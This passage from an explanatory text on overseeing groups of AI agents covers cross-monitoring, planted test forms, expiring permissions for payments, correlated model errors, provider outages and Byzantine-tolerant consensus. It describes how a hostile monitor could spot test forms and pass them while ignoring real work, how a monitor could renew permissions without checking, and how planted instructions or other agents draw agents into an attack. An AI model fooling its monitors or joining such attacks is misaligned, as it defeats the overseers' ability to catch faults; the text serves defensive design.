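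The monitor that reviews another monitor should belong to a different organisation. If an insurer's monitor leaves out the insurer's own faults, it would pass a review by another of the insurer's monitors with the same instructions. Two monitors also shouldn't review only each other, because if both failed, no working monitor would be reviewing either of them.

Test cases with known answers work faster. Suppose the group slips a form with a known fault into monitor 7's work every hour. A healthy monitor misses 10% of these, so a single miss is weak evidence that the monitor has failed. If the group acts after four misses in a row, it takes at most four hours to catch a monitor that approves everything. A healthy monitor would miss four in a row about once every 15 months, so testing all 20 monitors this way would cause a false alarm about every 23 days. Acting after three misses would be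 an hour faster but would cause a false alarm every two or three days.

The tests also need correct forms, or a monitor could pass by rejecting everything. The test forms must look like real work, because a hostile monitor that recognises them can do well on the tests and ignore everything else. Somebody must also withdraw the planted forms before they reach the customs office. The tests cover only faults that somebody thought of, so a monitor that catches every wrong customs code may still overlook an unfamiliar kind of fraud.

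### Permissions that lapse

All these checks leave some time when agents work unwatched. A lease is a permission that expires at a set time unless somebody renews it, and it limits what agents can do while unwatched.

In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed time-limited leases for computers that keep local copies of files from a server. While a computer holds a lease on a file, the server changes the file only with that computer's approval. If the computer has crashed, the server waits until the lease runs out. A crash can therefore delay a change but never leaves a computer with an outdated copy, and short leases limit the delay.

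For agents, the lease can cover risky actions such as payments:

1. Three monitors watch agent 57. Each one regularly checks its recent work and, if it finds nothing wrong, signs a permission with an expiry time.
2. Agent 57 attaches its permissions to every payment request.
3. The payment system refuses any request that doesn't carry at least two unexpired permissions from different monitors.
4. If two monitors fail or withhold their signatures, agent 57 soon loses the ability to pay. It can still do harmless work.

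The payment system has to enforce the expiry, since a hostile agent would ignore it. A dead monitor then causes a stoppage that people notice.

Leases also solve the problem of a coordinator cut off with the smaller part of a split group. The coordinator needs current leases from 101 of the 200 agents, and each agent promises not to support another coordinator until its lease has expired. The larger side waits for the old leases to expire before appointing a successor. With 30-second leases and clocks that agree to within a second, the wait is at most 31 seconds.

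### How long a lease should last

Let L be the length of the lease and ε the largest difference between the clocks of the monitor and the payment system. If the monitor fails just after a renewal and the payment system's clock is slow, agent 57 can pay without supervision for up to

exposure = L + ε

A shorter lease reduces this exposure but makes needless stoppages more likely. If the monitor renews every r seconds and a message takes up to d seconds to arrive, the agent has to stop when

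k = (L − ε − d) / r, rounded down,

renewals in a row go missing. The table assumes one monitor, a renewal every 10 seconds, one second each for clock error and delay, and a network that loses 1% of messages independently.

| Lease length | Longest exposure | Lost renewals that stop the agent | Time between needless stoppages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 seconds | 16 seconds | 1 | 17 minutes |
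| 30 seconds | 31 seconds | 2 | 28 hours |
| 60 seconds | 61 seconds | 5 | 3,200 years |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes 1 second | 29 | Practically unlimited |

The figure of 3,200 years holds only if heartbeat losses are independent. In the week-long test between Switzerland and Japan, runs of lost heartbeats would have made a 60-second lease lapse at least five times, but a five-minute lease would not have lapsed.

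According to reading notes on Gray and Cheriton's paper *Leases*, 10 seconds is an efficient lease length for files. That is too short for a monitor whose model needs 30 seconds to read an agent's recent work. Five minutes seems more reasonable for the 200 agents. The payment system can also cap what an agent may spend under each lease, which limits the exposure in euros as well as in time.

According to the same notes, leases rely on clocks that nearly agree. A payment system whose clock is ten minutes slow would accept a one-minute lease for eleven minutes. To avoid this, the payment system can send the monitor a random number to sign, and time the lease on its own clock from the moment it sends the number. Its clock then has to run at about the right speed, but it doesn't have to show the same time as the monitor's.

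The number of monitors that must agree matters as much as the length. Suppose each of agent 57's three monitors is unavailable 5% of the time, independently of the others. Agent 57 then has to stop for an average of 11 seconds a day if it needs one permission, 10 minutes if it needs two, and 3.4 hours if it needs all three. But if one permission is enough, a single careless or hostile monitor can keep agent 57 paying, so requiring two of three looks like the best compromise.

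Gray and Cheriton's guarantee excludes Byzantine failures, such as a monitor that renews every lease without looking at the work. That monitor would defeat the scheme, so the group still needs the hourly tests. The figure of 10 minutes a day holds only if the monitors fail independently. If all three use the same model provider and it is unavailable 5% of the time, agent 57 stops for 72 minutes a day.

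### What one shared cause does to five monitors

A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause disables or misleads several agents or monitors at once. Suppose five monitors check the same work and each misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, all five miss 0.1⁵, or 1 fault in 100,000. Now suppose that 2% of faults defeat all five, for example because every monitor works from the same incomplete checklist. If c is that share, m is each monitor's miss rate for the other faults and n is the number of monitors, then

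joint miss rate = c + (1 − c) × mⁿ = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00001 ≈ 2%

The group misses about 2,000 times as many faults as it would if the monitors failed independently. Adding five more monitors of the same kind would change almost nothing, because they would miss the same 2% of faults. Correcting half of the checklist's gaps would cut the misses by half.

Monitors can fail together because they share a model, provider, prompt, data source or lookup tool, or because the same engineer configured them all.

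### How often different models make the same mistake

Several measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that giving each monitor a different model helps less than one might expect.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but accurate models also shared more errors even when their companies and architectures differed. One pair of models from different companies gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information links the two models.

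The overlap can be even larger in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't show which one was right.

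Researchers often express such overlap as an effective number of judges. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, they carry about as much independent evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges whose errors are unrelated. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.4, no number of judges is worth more than 2.5.

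Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how one sentence relates to another, and took the majority view of 100 people as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, this would be expected on less than one item. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. People disagree on many of the items, which could explain some shared errors, but Kohli found that difficulty accounted for only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

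Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. Three leading models from different providers (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
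| Kohli's panel | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five smaller open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five smaller open ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

If two monitors each miss 8% of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.56, they both miss the same 4.8% of faults, compared with 0.6% if their misses were independent. The second monitor catches 92% of all faults but only about 40% of those the first one missed.

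*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds the same pattern in forecasting. It reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of that overlap is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster is wrong when an unlikely event happens.

Choosing monitors from different providers isn't enough to keep them from making the same mistakes. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different providers shared about as many errors as models from the same one. Mixing leading models with smaller ones gave the most independent evidence, since smaller models make more mistakes but different ones. But less accurate monitors also add noise. On one of the two data sets, a majority vote of the three leading models did better than a majority vote of the mixed panel of eleven, by 93.3% to 91.5%.

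In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to pick models that fail differently. They compressed pairs of texts by 38 models, because two texts with common patterns take less space when compressed together, and corrected for patterns that come only from using the same characters equally often. On ten separate sets of questions, the most different pairs of models shared about half as many wrong answers beyond chance as the most similar pairs. The link was weak, and on six of the ten sets it was too uncertain to rule out chance. The method might help shortlist models but can't replace a direct test.

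The hourly tests already show how often two monitors miss the same faults. Suppose monitors 7 and 15 have seen the same 1,000 planted faults and each missed 100. If their misses are independent, they should share about 10. If they share 50, the correlation between their misses is about 0.44, and the group should give one of them a different model or checklist.

The average correlation between votes can still make monitors look more independent than they are. In one of Hossain and colleagues' experiments, it fell from 0.22 to 0.07 while a bias shared by some of the judges spoiled more and more majority decisions. A group should therefore also check which monitors fail together and on what.

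All these studies used questions, comparisons or forecasts. None measured how often monitors miss the same misconduct by an agent, and that rate could be higher or lower than these figures.

### When a provider fails

Besides being misled by errors they share with agents, monitors can be disabled by outages. On 24 February 2026, a failure at Anthropic disrupted Claude's chat and developer tools at the same time, according to NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"*. If an agent and its monitor both used Claude, they could have stopped together.

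Using several providers may not prevent this. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that Grok was down for three and a half hours from 6:30 a.m. Pacific Time on 3 September 2026, and that several Claude models returned errors from about the same time until 9:16. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, traced its failure to a data centre in Memphis and apologised to unnamed partners that use its computers. A routing error at OpenAI began locking some users out of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex at 7:43.

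Anthropic rents computers from SpaceX, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, so a shared cause is plausible for the Grok and Claude outages. But Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) notes that public information hasn't confirmed a shared cause for any of the three outages. ITPro also mentions speculation that users switching from the failed services overloaded OpenAI. Whether or not that happened here, agents that all switch to the same backup provider risk overloading it.

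Cursor, a coding tool built on several models, blamed its problems on simultaneous trouble at Grok and Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Protos' *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* quotes Cursor's list of degraded services, which includes both the cloud agents that do the work and the review agents that check it.

The choice of provider still matters. Suppose each provider is down 0.5% of the time. An agent whose two monitors share a provider goes unwatched for 44 hours a year, compared with 13 minutes if the monitors use different providers that fail independently. But if both providers rent from one data centre that is down 0.1% of the time, the figure rises to about nine hours. The three organisations should therefore ask their providers where the models run.

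### Limiting how many agents the group removes

The group's own defences can make an outage worse. Suppose 120 of the 200 agents use one provider, and it fails for two and a half hours. Their small separate processes keep sending heartbeats, but their progress counters stop. After 15 minutes, their peers mark all 120 as stalled. If the group then removes them, the other 80 have to do all the work, which is two and a half times their usual load. Some of them reach their own providers' rate limits, stop making progress and look stalled too. When the provider recovers, 120 healthy agents have to rejoin, and the group has to reassign their monitors.

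Each suspicion in this example is correct, since the agents have stopped working, but it is a mistake to treat the 120 simultaneous failures as separate ones.

A limit on removals per hour prevents most of the damage. If each agent crashes once a month on average, the group should lose about 0.28 agents per hour, and four or more separate crashes in one hour would happen about once every seven months. A limit of three removals per hour would hardly ever delay a justified removal. In the outage, the group would remove 9 agents instead of 120. Better still, the group can stop all automatic removals once it reaches the limit, look for what the suspects have in common and call a person. Lifeguard makes a slow member allow for the possibility that it is at fault, and a limit applies similar caution to the whole group.

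Attackers can exploit the limit. If 30 agents turn hostile together, removing them three at a time takes nine hours. An attacker could also use up the limit by provoking false suspicions about healthy agents. The limit should therefore apply only to agents that are silent or stalled. Removals for revoked keys or proven lies need no limit, and neither do temporary restrictions. Monitors can let any number of leases lapse at once, which stops payments immediately and is easy to reverse.

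### Self-Anchored Consensus

Another approach is to keep doubtful agents in the group and have each member ignore the worst messages it receives. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proposes Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC) for agents that work on the same question and exchange answers with directly connected peers. SAC adapts a method engineers have long used to help sensors and robots agree on a number.

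1. Each agent answers the question, and its model scores the answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours.
3. It scores each neighbour's answer with its own model and ignores any confidence that the neighbour claims.
4. It discards the F answers with the lowest scores, but only those that score below its own.
5. Its model writes a new answer, based on its old one and the remaining answers with their scores.

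The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds, six in the tests. That takes 13 model calls per agent, or 91 for a group of seven.

F is the largest number of bad neighbours that any reliable agent may have, counting both hostile agents and honest ones that give wrong answers. The network must also be "(F + 1)-robust", meaning that for any two separate sets of agents, at least one set contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside its own set. These links allow some agent's information to reach everyone even after each agent has ignored F neighbours. Otherwise, two clusters could each ignore their few outside neighbours and settle on different answers.

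Seven agents can tolerate F = 3 if each is linked to all the others. Larger groups don't need to link every pair. For F = 3, 200 agents could have a fully connected core of seven, with each of the other 193 linked to four core members. That takes 793 links instead of 19,900. But the whole group then depends on the seven core agents, and an attacker would only have to capture four of them to exceed the limit of three.

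Lee and colleagues prove that each agent keeps at least one answer and that every answer it keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. This guarantee is modest because it concerns scores, and a model can give a wrong answer a high score.

Most of the tests used four strong agents, two weak ones and one attacker. The HMMT-25 test used four strong agents and three attackers. The comparison method, CP-WBFT, relies on agents' self-reported confidence, and the attackers always claimed to be certain. The table shows how often the majority of honest agents was right, with ranges for different networks.

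| Questions and strong model | Strong agents before any exchange | SAC | CP-WBFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 MATH problems, GPT-4o mini | 77–81% | 78–79% | 38–49% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 68% | 73–75% | 47–50% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74–78% | 77–83% | 0% |
| HMMT-25, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 93% | 10% |

SAC clearly protects agents from attackers that lie about their confidence. Its benefit over a single strong agent is much smaller. It had no such benefit on the 100 MATH problems, and on HMMT-25 the strong agents would have done better working alone.

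The attack was also easy to detect because the attackers sent answers a weak model had given to unrelated questions and didn't agree on a plausible wrong answer. The largest group had nine agents. In MeshHeal's tests, SAC lost accuracy when two of the six agents declined.

### Whether the limit F is believable

In each of Lee and colleagues' tests, all the strong agents ran on the same model, which makes F hard to justify. Suppose an agent has six neighbours, each wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, more than three of them are wrong on 0.13% of questions. If the shared model causes all six to fail together on 2% of questions, more than three are wrong on about 2.1%, roughly 17 times as often. On those shared failures, the agent's own model is wrong too, so the agent gives the shared wrong answer a high score and may discard a correct one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge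 this danger for a single overconfident agent.

Planted instructions raise the same problem. If a sentence in an email can take over one agent, it can probably take over others that use the same model and read the same email. Agents can also draw each other into misconduct. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents (58%) had joined an attack, which exceeds the usual fault limits of a third or a half.

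A group can set a more believable limit on bad members by assuming that all agents running the same model can fail together. Under the quorum rule n > 3f, the 200 agents can tolerate at most 66 bad members. If they use three models, at least one model runs 67 or more agents, so its failure alone exceeds the limit. With four models running 50 agents each, the group survives the failure of any one model, provided the models fail independently.

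The measurements cast doubt on that condition, since the eleven models in Hossain and colleagues' test were equivalent to fewer than four independent judges. Adding a check that uses no model may help more than adding a fifth model. For example, an ordinary program can compare the totals on a customs form and an invoice, and it will catch a mismatch even if every model in the group missed it.
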